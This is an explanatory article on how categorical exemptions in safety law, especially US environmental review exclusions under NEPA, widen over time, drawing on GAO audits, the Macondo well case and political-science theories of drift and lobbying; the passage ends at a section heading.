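# How categorical exemptions in safety law widen over time, and what limits them

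## What is a categorical exemption, and why do safety laws have them?

Safety laws impose duties, such as testing a drug before selling it, registering stock before offering it, or studying a project's environmental effects before building it. Nearly all of these laws also contain categorical exemptions, which name kinds of activity, product or firm to which a duty does not apply. Legislators or officials judge the whole class in advance, so nobody has to examine each member. Such exemptions are common in environmental, financial and medical law, and the newer laws on artificial intelligence have them too. Many have come to cover more than their drafters intended, sometimes for good reasons.

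U.S. officials have used exemptions from the same law to approve both a shed repair and an offshore oil well without a separate environmental study of either project. In March 2018 the federal government decided to repair the metal roof of a storage shed, a project the Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination* (2018) describes in one line. In 2009 the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's plan to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The drilling rig exploded on April 20, 2010, in nearly 5,000 feet of water, killing eleven crew members and starting an enormous oil spill. The agency had studied spills in broad reviews of drilling in the region, but its reviewers did not analyze the effects of a spill at that particular site, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals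 Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010).

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider environmental effects before they act. An agency that expects significant effects writes an environmental impact statement. If it is unsure, it writes a shorter environmental assessment to find out. If the project belongs to a class that the agency has already judged harmless, it usually writes neither.

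### The kinds of exemption

"Exemption" is the general term for any rule that releases a defined class of actions, products or firms from a duty that would otherwise apply. In 2005, for instance, Congress exempted the fluids that gas producers use in hydraulic fracturing from duties under the Safe Drinking Water Act. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a study of how US law lifts obligations, distinguishes two kinds of relief. Carveouts are written into a rule and cover everyone who fits the description, while dispensations are granted later to one party at a time. A categorical exemption is a carveout in this sense.

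A categorical exclusion is a class of government actions that an agency or legislature has declared exempt from detailed environmental review. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal government's land, has exclusions for building snow fences and nesting platforms for wild birds. An exclusion is distinctive because it depends on the kind of action and comes with an extraordinary-circumstances check, a case-by-case test that can return a normally exempt action to full review. For that reason, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service rejects the word "exemption" and calls an exclusion an abbreviated form of compliance. That is a fair description of the law, but it makes sense to count exclusions among the exemptions because an excluded project does not need an environmental assessment or impact statement, the part of the review that costs money and produces information.

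A de minimis threshold is a quantity below which a duty does not apply because the matter is considered trivial. For example, a company that sells a small enough amount of stock to the public can skip the normal registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The exemption depends on the amount, whatever the kind of activity. Some size limits look similar but have a different motive. The Affordable Care Act requires employers with fifty or more full-time workers to provide health insurance, and that cutoff reflects concern about the burden on small firms at least as much as triviality.

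A safe harbor requires a firm to meet certain conditions, and in return the law treats the firm as complying or protects it from liability. For example, a US website host does not owe damages for pirated material its users uploaded if it promptly removes the material after a complaint and meets some further conditions.

Grandfathering exempts what already existed when a rule took effect. For example, certain pollution limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970 applied only to new or heavily modified plants, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants running.

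A waiver releases a named party from a rule that stays in force for everyone else. The Federal Aviation Administration grants waivers to drone operators who show that they can fly just as safely by another method. Granting a waiver requires someone to review the particular case, and a categorical exemption is meant to avoid that review.

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's choice not to enforce a duty that remains in law, as when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended enforcement of a range of rules early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Firms get no lasting assurance, because the regulator can change its mind. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, attribute the practice to the cost of enforcement. They add that when a state leaves a clear rule unenforced, firms learn that the state may lack the capacity to enforce it, and they can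 break it with some impunity. An announced policy of non-enforcement that covers a whole class works much like a carveout, and Coglianese and colleagues place it on the border between their two groups.

### Why lawmakers exempt whole classes

The simplest reason is money. The best US figures, though old, are in GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. From 2003 through 2012 the Department of Energy paid contractors a median of $1.4 million for an impact statement and $65,000 for an assessment. An exclusion there usually took a day or two. (Not everywhere: the Forest Service needed 177 days on average in 2012, against 565 for an assessment.)

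Those prices matter because there are so many cases. More than 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to NEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), and CEQ has estimated that about 95% of reviews are exclusions. If agencies had to write an assessment for each of those 95,000 or so actions, the bill would be about $6 billion a year at the Energy Department's median price, or about $285 million at $3,000, the lowest price the department paid. The real figure would probably fall well short of $6 billion, since many excluded jobs are on the scale of repainting a building, but for most of those jobs there would be nothing to report even in a $3,000 document.

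The argument for categorical exemptions depends on expected harm, meaning the probability of damage multiplied by its size. A review that costs *c* and averts a fraction *f* of a project's expected harm *h* is worth doing when *f* × *h* is greater than *c*. Exempting a whole class makes sense when *h* is so small that almost no project in the class is worth reviewing, and when finding the few that are would cost about as much as reviewing them all. If officials can identify the risky projects cheaply, they can keep reviewing those and exempt the rest.

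One weakness of the argument is that the costs of review are easier to measure than the benefits. GAO found that information about the benefits of NEPA reviews was mostly qualitative, such as giving the public a say and helping planners discover design problems before they become expensive. Disputes about a particular class probably tilt toward exemption because they weigh a dollar figure for the cost of review against a few success stories.

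An agency can also reuse a class judgment with little extra work. The Interior Department compiles a written record, consults CEQ and publishes a notice only once for each exclusion it creates. According to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026), which promotes the administration's changes, seven of the department's bureaus estimate that they applied a single exclusion, for controlling invasive species, nearly 200 times in one year. A firm that fits an exemption's description also knows how it will be treated before it spends anything, and the agency can keep its staff for the large cases.

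Agencies seem to sort projects roughly this way. Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, analyzed about 32,000 reviews of energy projects and found that 91% were exclusions. Solar projects with more generating capacity tended to get more intensive reviews.

Not every exemption is based on low risk, though. Coglianese and colleagues attribute the exemption for fracturing fluids to lobbying by gas producers, and Congress did not base it on a finding that the fluids were safe to drink. The wording of an exemption may not show whether it came from lobbying or from a finding of low risk.

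### What a class judgment misses

An agency that creates an exclusion decides that a kind of action does not *normally* have significant effects, but the unusual cases may cause almost all the harm. For example, according to the Minerals Management Service's own documents, which CEQ quotes, there were about 7 blowouts per 1,000 offshore wells started, and only 21% of blowouts spilled oil or drilling fluid, or roughly 1.5 spills per 1,000 wells. An official who presumed that the next well would not have a spill was right more than 998 times out of 1,000, but the presumption was still a poor guide to how much damage wells could do.

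In 1973 the EPA exempted ships' discharges, including ballast water, from water-pollution requirements because, as one of its officials later put it, the subject seemed "not an important area to deal with". Ships then brought zebra mussels into the Great Lakes in their ballast water, and the mussels now clog pipes and cause millions of dollars of damage a year. Most discharges may well have been harmless, but a few carried the mussels, and a few can be enough for an invasive species to establish itself.

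The extraordinary-circumstances check is meant to catch such cases, but it works only if someone looks for them. Under the Department of the Interior's *Listing of Departmental categorical exclusions*, officials need not document their reliance on a listed exclusion. When they leave no record, an outsider cannot tell whether they considered a project's unusual features or simply applied the exclusion.

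### Three ways to measure an exemption

People who argue about the size of an exemption often have different quantities in mind.

One measure of an exemption's width is which classes its text names and how broadly it describes them. This is the easiest measure to check because anyone can read the text. But it is a weak guide to how often the exemption is used, since a broad exemption may go unused while a narrow one is applied in thousands of cases.

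Another is how often officials or firms use it, either as a count or as a share of all cases, like the 91% and 95% figures above. Those figures are less reliable than they look. Most agencies do not routinely count their exclusions, and officials at the Energy Department and the Forest Service told GAO that their totals leave out some routine ones. Many exclusions also cover paperwork and research grants that involve no construction. Zapatka and Landau warn that a few major projects can have an outsized impact, and that a count of exclusions does not measure whether each decision was sound.

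The most important measure for safety is risk-weighted coverage, the share of expected harm, rather than of cases, that remains subject to the duty. For example, 1,000 projects might include 990 with an expected harm of 0.01 units each and 10 with an expected harm of 5 units each. The small projects account for 9.9 units and the large ones for 50, or 59.9 in total. Exempting the 990 small projects reduces risk-weighted coverage from 100% to about 83%, and exempting one large project as well reduces it to about 75%.

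| | 990 small projects exempt | One large project exempt as well |
|---|---|---|
| Share of projects exempt | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Expected harm exempt | 9.9 units (17%) | 14.9 units (25%) |
| Risk-weighted coverage | 83% | 75% |

The first step removes 99% of cases from review, along with about 17% of the harm, which many people would consider worthwhile. The second step barely changes the usage figures but reduces coverage by about 8 percentage points. Expected harm per exempt project rises from 0.010 to 0.015, so someone who looked only at averages would still call the class harmless.

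The example also shows how much the measure depends on the harm assigned to small projects. If each one actually carried a harm of 0.05, exempting them would remove half of the total harm from review. The harm per exempt project is the number officials are least likely to know, because nobody studies those projects. For most real exemptions, risk-weighted coverage can only be estimated roughly, but it is still a better thing to estimate than the number of forms filed.

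An exemption widens when it starts to cover conduct that was previously subject to the duty, or when the conduct it already covers comes to account for a larger share of the expected harm. The first can happen when lawmakers rewrite the text or officials interpret or enforce it more loosely. The second can happen through drift, a change in what an exemption covers when its text stays the same but the world changes, as when drilling moves into much deeper water. More frequent use does not by itself mean that an exemption has widened. A department that repairs twice as many roofs will record twice as many exclusions, even though the exemption is no wider.

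Widening in this sense can be a mistake or a correction. Suppose a drafting error had made five of the small projects subject to review. Exempting them would lower risk-weighted coverage by less than a tenth of a point and save five reviews. If an official instead moved one large project into the exempt class, coverage would fall by a hundred times as much, and only one review would be saved.

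## By what mechanisms does an exemption widen?

Officials widen some exemptions deliberately, but many widen without any government decision. Suppose, for example, that a state requires an engineer to review every dam before the owner fills it, but exempts "farm ponds" that hold less than 10 million gallons. The legislators reason that if a dam that small fails, it will flood only the farmer's own field.

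### Widening by official decision

The most obvious way to widen the exemption is to amend its text. After a drought, for example, farmers ask for bigger ponds, and the legislature raises the limit from 10 million gallons to 20 million. The change is public, and opponents can fight it beforehand. It may also be right. If decades of records show that dams of that size almost never fail, the old limit was wasting engineers' time. But each amendment becomes the starting point for the next. Legislators who would have refused to raise the limit from 10 million gallons to 25 million in one step may see little harm in raising it from 20 million.

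Officials can also widen an exemption by reinterpreting its text. Landowners ask the state dam office what counts as a farm, and the office publishes guidance that includes any property that sells produce. A resort with a vegetable stand can now claim the exemption for farm ponds, though the legislature never voted to exempt resorts. Short-term health insurance plans in the US are exempt from the Affordable Care Act's ban on turning away people with existing illnesses. As Coglianese and colleagues describe, the first Trump administration similarly redefined "short-term" so that more plans qualified. Healthy people could then leave for the cheaper plans, which threatened to raise premiums for the sicker people who stayed behind. The administration used a formal regulation, which is more public than guidance, but in both cases the exemption grew without a legislative vote.

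A second agency can copy the exemption. The state highway department also builds embankments that hold back water, and instead of studying them it adopts the farm-pond exemption and cites the dam office's findings. Those findings concerned ponds surrounded by fields, but the highway department's ponds are next to roads. US agencies borrow environmental exclusions from one another in much the same way. Copying saves work when the two activities are alike, but someone has to check that they are.

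Temporary relief can become permanent through renewal. In a dry summer the governor suspends all dam reviews for six months. By the time it runs out, builders have planned projects around the suspension. Ending it would visibly hurt people who can complain, so the governor extends it. After nineteen renewals, the six-month suspension has lasted ten years. Coglianese and colleagues quote a comparison by Sean Croston, who has written about regulatory exemptions: a child who may stay up late on most nights has a new bedtime.

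Case-by-case waivers can also widen. The chief counsel of the national commission on the Macondo oil spill found that federal officials had made it routine to excuse deepwater drillers from certain rules, most of them about testing the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency. Officials approved some exceptions for the Macondo well only days before it blew out.

### Widening without a decision

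Owners can reshape an activity to fit the exemption. The resort wants a 27-million-gallon lake, which would need a review, so it builds three exempt ponds of 9 million gallons each, one below the other on the same slope. If the top dam fails, the water may carry away the two below it and send all 27 million gallons into the valley at once. Building the three ponds is avoision, conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Not all reshaping is avoision. An owner who gives up on the lake and digs a single 9-million-gallon pond has done roughly what the legislators hoped for. Coglianese and colleagues add that the damage from an exemption may not appear for years, because firms need time to work out how to rearrange their business to fit it.

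Small exempt actions can also add up. Suppose each farm pond holds back 0.1% of a creek's summer flow. One pond, or even ten, makes no difference to the fish, but three hundred hold back 30%, and the fish die. Here, though not in every case, more frequent use widens the exemption, because the harm that one more pond causes depends on how many there already are. The original finding that a farm pond is harmless is false for the three-hundredth, but an engineer who looked at that pond by itself would probably still call it harmless.

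An exemption can widen when new technology falls under an old category. A company develops a way to extract metals from salty groundwater in an ordinary farm pond, and farmers begin filling their ponds with toxic brine. The legislators had water in mind when they wrote the exemption, but they set the limit in gallons, so a 9-million-gallon pond of brine is exempt from the start. To bring it under review, someone has to notice the problem and persuade the legislature to act, and by then the brine farmers may have organized to defend the exemption.

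Drift can happen without any change in what the owners do. Suppose a pond's dam and the amount of water behind it have stayed the same since 1980, but a developer has built sixty houses in the field below. A failure that would once have flooded a cornfield could now kill people. The exemption's text and the share of ponds it exempts have not changed, but the law now covers a smaller share of the total risk.

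### The arithmetic of a fixed dollar line

Drift is easiest to calculate when a law sets its threshold in dollars. At an inflation rate *i*, a fixed sum *L* is worth *L* / (1 + *i*)^*t* in first-year prices after *t* years. At 3% inflation, prices multiply by 1.03^40, or about 3.26, over 40 years, so a fixed sum keeps about 31% of its value.

Inflation lowers the real value of a fixed dollar threshold, which widens an exemption for those above the line and narrows one for those below it. Suppose a law lets companies sell risky investments without the usual disclosures to any household worth more than $1 million, on the theory that rich people can look after themselves. (US securities law has a wealth test of this type.) Suppose also that 1% of households qualify at first, and that household wealth then rises only as fast as prices. Wealth near the top roughly follows a Pareto distribution,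 in which the share of households above a line is proportional to the line raised to a negative power. If that power is −1.5, a doubling of prices halves the line in real terms and multiplies the share above it by 2^1.5, raising it from 1% to about 2.8%.

| Years since the law passed | Value of the $1 million line in first-year dollars | Line that would keep pace with prices | Share of households above the unchanged line |
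|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1.00 million | 1.0% |
| 10 | $744,000 | $1.34 million | 1.6% |
| 20 | $554,000 | $1.81 million | 2.4% |
| 30 | $412,000 | $2.43 million | 3.8% |
| 40 | $307,000 | $3.26 million | 5.9% |

After 40 years, the law leaves almost six times as many households unprotected, although none has become richer in real terms. If wealth grew faster than prices, the exemption would widen even faster.

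Suppose a law exempts workshops with yearly sales below $1 million from safety inspections. A workshop that sold $500,000 worth of goods in the first year, and still sells the same quantity 40 years later, takes in about $1.63 million because of inflation and has lost its exemption. Its owner has done nothing new and has a fair complaint. Raising the line to $3.26 million would only restore the original exemption. But legislators like round numbers, and they may expect more inflation. If they choose $5 million, they exempt workshops up to about 53% larger in real terms than the largest ones originally exempted.

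Few of the people who benefit from the old wealth line will ask for it to be raised, and most of the households that have lost protection do not know it. Workshop owners, however, learn that they have lost their exemption as soon as an inspector arrives. If legislators act mainly on complaints, they will leave the wealth line alone and raise the workshop line, and both exemptions will tend to widen over time. The workshop exemption narrows between increases, so the increases alone overstate its growth.

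### Drift as a political strategy

The term "drift" comes from research on social programs. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that drift is often deliberate. People who want a policy to cover less do not need to repeal it if they can block the updates that would keep it working.

The political scientist Hacker distinguished drift from three other kinds of policy change. The likely kind depends on how easily the people who run a policy can change it from within and how hard it is to pass new legislation.

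| | Policy is hard to bend from inside | Policy is easy to bend from inside |
|---|---|---|
| New legislation is hard to pass | **Drift**: the pond limit stays the same while houses go up below the dams | **Conversion**: the dam office reinterprets "farm" |
| New legislation is easier to pass | **Layering**: legislators add an exemption for golf courses beside the old one | **Revision**: legislators rewrite the exemption |

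Hacker's "textbook example" of drift is an exemption. In 1974 Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, mainly to regulate pensions. A little-noticed clause exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Insurers then ran most plans and pooled risk across many workplaces, and states had sole authority over private health insurance. Large employers rushed to finance their own plans so they could escape state rules and stop sharing risk with other firms. After that, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which Hacker says they did fairly easily.

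The case is good evidence that a group can protect a widening exemption just by blocking changes. It is weaker evidence that the world changed around a fixed rule, because the employers moved into the exempt class on purpose, much as the resort with three ponds did. It is also hard to know how many employers would have financed their own plans anyway to save money.

Drift can also work against people who want less regulation. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, examined four US cases and classified welfare and disability insurance as programs that expanded through drift. Protection shrank in labor law and health care. They expect drift to be most common where parties are polarized, many people can veto a change, and the law has no automatic updating such as inflation indexing. They also argue that drift creates pressure for its own correction, because the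 losers organize and new groups form to represent them. Congress eventually passed major revisions in health care and welfare, but not in labor law or disability insurance. The cases are weak evidence of how often drift gets corrected, because Galvin and Hacker picked them to include both outcomes. The argument also fits the workshop owners better than the households above the wealth line, who would have to discover their loss before they could organize.

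### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

An older theory explains why people who lose from an exemption may never organize against it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. In a large group, each person gains from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, so most people leave the work to others. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries can use this advantage to obtain regulation that serves their interests.

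Suppose an exemption saves twenty firms $1 million each a year and costs ten million residents $3 each in extra illness. The residents lose $30 million and the firms gain $20 million, so the exemption does more harm than good. But any of the firms would pay a lobbyist $100,000 to keep it, while no resident would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $3.

Several of the cases that Coglianese and colleagues collected fit the theory. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration tightened its limits on benzene, a carcinogen, it covered refineries and other petrochemical plants but left out 800,000 gas station workers. Those workers were probably not highly unionized, and nobody challenged the omission in the lawsuit over the rule. Coglianese and colleagues also cite a study of EPA air-pollution rules that found comments asking the agency to strengthen a rule were rarer and less successful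 than comments asking it to weaken one.

In another of their cases, the losers were organized too. Federal law lets the EPA excuse small refineries from buying renewable-fuel credits if buying them would cause disproportionate hardship. In 2018 the agency excused a large refinery owned by the billionaire Carl Icahn, a former adviser to President Trump. His refining business had just reported a quarterly profit of nearly $147 million. Renewable-fuel producers, who stood to lose sales and had a trade association, fought the EPA's hardship exemptions in court.

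The theory is harder to test across the whole of federal law. Coglianese and colleagues found that agriculture and mining regulations have relatively few exempting words, even though both industries have plenty of lobbyists, while tax regulations have the most. They suggest that established firms may want strict rules because the rules keep out competitors, which is close to Stigler's own view. That could be true, but a theory that predicts both many exemptions and few is hard to refute. It is probably most useful for studying a particular exemption, where one can count who gains and who loses and check whether the losers know they are losing.

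### Slippery slopes

Olson's argument does not explain why people who opposed an exemption might later vote to enlarge it. The law professor Eugene Volokh offers several explanations in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope broadly, as a case where a decision that a person may like makes it materially more likely that *others* will later make a decision that the person opposes, even if the two decisions are not logically connected.

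One of Volokh's examples concerns school vouchers, which parents can use to pay for private schools. The choices are no vouchers, vouchers for secular schools only, and vouchers for all private schools, and changing the law takes 55% of the vote. A proposal to go directly from no vouchers to vouchers for all fails with 50%. Vouchers for secular schools pass with 60%. A proposal to include religious schools then also passes with 60%, because 20% of voters prefer no vouchers but think that leaving out religious schools is the worst choice. Repeal would get only 50%, so vouchers for all remain, even though no voter has changed their mind.

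An exemption for farm ponds can widen even when some legislators want engineers to review every pond. Once farmers are exempt, those legislators may think it unfair to keep reviewing golf clubs. Officials may also exempt golf clubs to avoid arguing about what counts as a farm. Volokh calls the first an equality slope and the second an administration-cost slope. He also describes a political-power slope, in which a decision creates or strengthens a group that then pushes for more, and a small-change slope, in which each step is too minor for busy people to oppose.

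Volokh's slopes depend on voters having particular preferences. If voters were well informed and everyone who favored one extreme preferred the middle position to the other extreme, a majority could adopt the middle position and stop there. The voucher example requires 30% of voters to rank the middle position last, and nobody knows how common such views are among the people who write exemptions. Volokh says he did not look closely at decisions by agencies, which write many exemptions, and that his analysis "cries out for empirical research." He also acknowledges that a first step can make the next one less likely. Farmers who have won an exemption may stop lobbying, and the golf clubs may be too weak to win one alone.

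A slippery slope can also lead to a better result. Volokh suggests that US courts may have gone down one when they extended free-speech protection from political advocacy to entertainment in 1948, and later to most sexually themed speech. They did so partly because the line between politics and entertainment was hard to draw. Many people would say these extensions corrected the law.

### What word counts show

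Coglianese and colleagues tried to measure how common exemptions are, which individual cases cannot show. Researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center had already measured regulation by counting words that impose duties, such as "shall" and "must". Coglianese and colleagues repeated that count and added five words that lift duties: "waive", "exclude", "except", "exempt" and "variance". To check the method, they had two people with legal training read 150 randomly chosen words in context. The words had the expected meaning 95% of the time.

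| Source | Duty-lifting words | Duty-imposing words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Federal Register* (the government's journal of rules and notices), 2016 | 146,894 | 746,742 | 1 to 5.1 |
| *Code of Federal Regulations* (regulations in force), 2017 | 241,225 | 1,429,897 | 1 to 5.9 |
| *United States Code* (federal statutes), 2019 | 80,566 | 524,647 | 1 to 6.5 |

In 1,210 rules with large economic effects, issued between 1982 and 2016, there was one duty-lifting word for every 6.0 duty-imposing words, and 84% of the rules contained at least one duty-lifting word. Exemptions are clearly a normal part of US regulation. Coglianese and colleagues think these figures understate the importance of exemptions, because a single sentence may let an official waive hundreds of duties, and enforcement discretion may not appear in a rule's text at all.

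Coglianese and colleagues argue that administrative law restrains agencies less when they lift duties than when they impose them. After the public has commented on a draft rule, an agency must ask for comments again before adding an unrelated duty, but it can usually drop a duty without doing so. Former White House reviewers told them that only costs count toward the $100 million threshold that triggers a full economic analysis, so an exemption that saves firms $100 million would not trigger one. Waivers for particular firms get even less scrutiny. In a sample of 75 statutory provisions that authorize such waivers, they found lists of the recipients for only 20%.

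There is a case for the imbalance, since a new duty forces people to spend money under threat of punishment, and American administrative law developed largely to protect them from that. But the gas station workers also had something to lose, and the law gave them less help protecting it.

If lighter procedures made exemptions grow faster than duties, the ratio of duty-lifting to duty-imposing words should rise. That ratio has risen in the *Federal Register* since 1936, but the *Register* records each year's publications, including proposals and notices, and doesn't show how much exemption is in force. In the *Code of Federal Regulations*, duty-lifting words increased by about 20% from 2005 to 2017 and duty-imposing words by 23%, so the ratio barely moved. This is some evidence against the idea that exemptions are outgrowing duties, though it covers only thirteen years.

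Counting the duty-lifting words in the *Code* at one time cannot show growth, and even yearly counts would miss most of the mechanisms described above. About half of those words are "except", which may introduce an important exemption or a trivial one. Six times as many households could qualify under the wealth line, and the valley below the farm pond could fill with houses, without adding a word to the law. If a legislature doubled the pond limit, only a number would change, so the count would stay the same.

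## How did exclusions become the normal form of US environmental review?

The National Environmental Policy Act did not mention categorical exclusions until 2023. As passed in 1969, it required agencies to write a detailed statement before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment, but did not explain how to handle the far larger number of actions that would not. The White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) addressed those actions in 1978 with rules that set up three levels of review.

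### Three levels of review

An environmental impact statement is the most thorough form of environmental review. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, compares the project with reasonable alternatives, and explains its final decision in writing. In an analysis published by the Clean Air Task Force, Zapatka and Landau found that statements for low-carbon energy projects took a median of 33 months. In 2023 Congress set a normal limit of two years for impact statements.

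An environmental assessment took a median of 10 months for the same kinds of project. It ends either in a finding of no significant impact, which lets the project go ahead, or in a decision to write the full statement.

Applying an exclusion takes days or weeks. An official checks that the project fits the exclusion's wording and then looks for extraordinary circumstances. The Interior Department's list of such circumstances includes effects on endangered species, wetlands, historic sites and drinking-water aquifers.

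Agencies can also write one broad statement about a whole region and refer back to it when they approve individual projects there. This practice, called tiering, saves them from studying the same air and wildlife again for every well. So a project with no study of its own may still have had some review.

### The early rules

In 1978 CEQ defined an exclusion as a class of actions that "do not individually or cumulatively have a significant effect on the human environment". An agency applying that definition to the farm ponds described earlier would have had to consider the combined effect of three hundred ponds on the creek, even if one pond alone was harmless.

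Five years later CEQ advised agencies to describe their exclusions with broad criteria and a few examples, because it thought lists of specific activities were too inflexible. It also strongly discouraged agencies from writing extra documents to show that an exclusion applied.

This was good advice for roof repairs, because an agency that tries to list every harmless activity will leave some out, and its staff will then have to write assessments of them. But broad wording leaves more to the judgment of the official who applies it, and without documents nobody can check that judgment later. The advice is probably also one reason good figures on the growth of exclusions in the 1980s and 1990s are hard to find.

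Agencies sometimes dropped exclusions as well. Before 1989, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) had exclusions that covered oil and gas drilling permits, according to officials quoted in GAO's *Energy Policy Act of 2005* (2009). By 2005 those exclusions were gone, and the bureau put every permit that would disturb new ground through environmental review.

### Exclusions written by Congress

Congress can also create exclusions. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) describes two ways it does so. One is to direct an agency to write the exclusion. The agency then has to show that the class of actions is normally harmless, and it can adjust the wording later. In 2015, for instance, Congress told the Transportation Department to propose new exclusions for railroad projects, and the department revised its wording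 for soil tests and similar surveys after public comment.

Congress can also write the exclusion directly into law. Nobody then has to show that the class of projects is harmless, and the exclusion can stay in force even if the projects turn out to do significant damage, because only Congress can change it.

Congress itself created five exclusions in section 390 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 to speed up oil and gas development on federal land. GAO counted the drilling permits that BLM approved using each exclusion in fiscal years 2006 through 2008, but warned that the split among the five is approximate.

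| Exempt activity | Main condition | Drilling permits |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing less than 5 acres | No more than 150 acres disturbed on the whole lease, and an earlier review of the site | 889 |
| Drilling at an existing well site | Other drilling there within the past five years | 1,387 |
| Drilling in a developed field | A plan or review from the past five years that foresaw the drilling | 3,809 |
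| Laying a pipeline | A corridor approved within the past five years | 0 |
| Maintaining a minor activity | No construction or major renovation of a building | 2 |

BLM used the exclusions for about 6,100 of roughly 22,000 drilling permits, or 28%, and for about 800 other approvals. Three field offices, in Wyoming, New Mexico and Utah, issued two-thirds of those permits. Headquarters counted about 1,150 fewer approvals than the auditors did, mostly because some offices approved several wells with one document and counted it as one approval.

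The auditors also read a random sample of 215 decision documents from all 26 offices that had used the exclusions. The sample was too small to support a national estimate, but they found six kinds of violation. In 31 cases an office had used one document to approve several wells, although the law covers drilling "an" oil or gas well. The office in Glenwood Springs, Colorado, approved eight wells that way. In five cases the Glenwood Springs office or the one in Rawlins, Wyoming, used the exclusion for existing well sites to approve wells on undrilled sites. In 2007 the Rawlins office also approved a pipeline in a corridor dating from 1994, eight years after the five-year limit had run out.

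Officials in 85% of the offices sampled also failed to follow BLM's own guidance, most often by not explaining why an exclusion applied. BLM had told its staff not to check section 390 projects for extraordinary circumstances, but the auditors found 21 documents from three offices in which staff had checked anyway.

How much harm the errors did is unclear. Gaffigan (2011), testifying for GAO in *Energy Policy Act of 2005*, told Congress that the errors looked like honest mistakes by people applying a new law. BLM officials thought they would probably have approved the same projects after a full review. Gaffigan agreed that this was likely, but said a full review might have changed where the wells went or the conditions attached to them, and would have given the public more information about their effects.

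The loss of review was also smaller than the number of permits suggests. Often the exclusion replaced only a memo concluding that earlier studies already covered the project. Officials in offices that seldom used the exclusions said each one saved a few hours of staff time. The loss was probably greatest where wells stood close together. An official in Pinedale, Wyoming, told the auditors that the office could approve wells one at a time without studying their combined effects, which an ordinary review would have required. Other officials considered such a study redundant because BLM had already studied combined effects in its regional plans.

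### The fight over section 390

According to *Impact of Energy Policy Act of 2005* (Pool 2011), testimony by the deputy director of the Bureau of Land Management, the bureau told its field offices in September 2005 that they had to use the new exclusions wherever they applied and did not need to check for extraordinary circumstances. In 2008 it made the exclusions optional but still did not require that check.

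That year environmental groups sued over 30 gas wells near Nine Mile Canyon in Utah. BLM settled in March 2010. In a new memo that May, it ordered its offices to check for extraordinary circumstances and ruled out several practices that GAO had criticized.

The Western Energy Alliance, an oil and gas trade group, then sued over the memo. A federal judge in Wyoming blocked it nationwide in August 2011, ruling that BLM had in effect written a regulation without first asking for public comment. The judge did not decide whether section 390 allows the check.

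The industry lawyers' argument about procedure was reasonable, but it would also have applied to BLM's 2005 memo, which loosened review and was issued without public notice too. The lawsuit over that looser policy ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the point. As a result, the 2005 memo stayed in force for more than four years, while the later memo tightening review lasted fifteen months.

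BLM has kept this check for some later exclusions written by Congress. The 2021 infrastructure law created exclusions for certain pipelines that collect oil and gas from wells and for strips of land cleared to stop wildfires. When the Department of the Interior (2024) added both to BLM's procedures, it noted that it could not change their terms but said the bureau would still look for extraordinary circumstances.

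BLM also still uses exclusions to approve wells in fields it has recently studied. In 2020 it approved a plan for 5,000 wells over ten years in Converse County, Wyoming, based on a full impact statement. In August and September 2025 it wrote two shorter assessments, then relied on them to approve another 60 drilling permits through 20 exclusions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior*. These were probably section 390 exclusions, since the third of those covers wells in recently studied fields.

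In February 2026 the judge in that case ruled against the 2020 statement because BLM had refused to study a slower pace of drilling. Drilling continued after the ruling, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Huge Wyoming 5,000-Well Oil Project Loses In Court, But Drilling Continues* (2026). The case shows that an exclusion that depends on an earlier study has the same gaps as that study, and the people who live nearby may have no later document to challenge.

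### The Macondo well

The Interior Department wrote the exclusion that covered the Macondo well in the 1980s, long before section 390 and before deepwater drilling became common. It exempted the approval of exploration plans in the central and western Gulf of Mexico, with several exceptions, including ones for "relatively untested deep water" and "new or unusual technology".

A reader in the 1980s would probably have expected the first exception to cover a well in nearly 5,000 feet of water, but the department had not defined the phrase by depth. By 2009 companies had drilled many wells in very deep water, and each successful well made the next one seem better tested. The exception therefore narrowed as drilling moved farther offshore, even though its wording stayed the same. A limit of 1,000 feet would have been cruder, but it would not have shifted as companies gained experience.

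Congress had also given officials only 30 days to act on an exploration plan, far too little time for an impact statement, so they relied on the agency's broad regional reviews instead.

After the blowout, CEQ reviewed the agency's procedures and recommended that Interior reconsider its offshore exclusions because deepwater drilling was becoming more complex and risky. The national commission on the spill was harsher, concluding that the agency had done no meaningful review of the well under the environmental law and that the area's abundant deep-sea life could have justified treating the plan as an extraordinary circumstance.

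In August 2010 Interior announced that it would limit offshore exclusions to low-risk activities while it reviewed the exclusions. It then required site-specific assessments for deepwater drilling plans, and in March 2011 it approved the first plan under that requirement, from Shell. It also broke up the Minerals Management Service. At first, though, the department left the exclusion's text alone and tightened its practice by memorandum, which a court can easily undo, as the Wyoming ruling later showed.

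An assessment of the Macondo site might have led BP and the government to prepare better for a large spill. It might not have prevented the blowout, which resulted from failures in cementing and testing the well, work that environmental reviewers do not normally examine.

### The guidance of 2010

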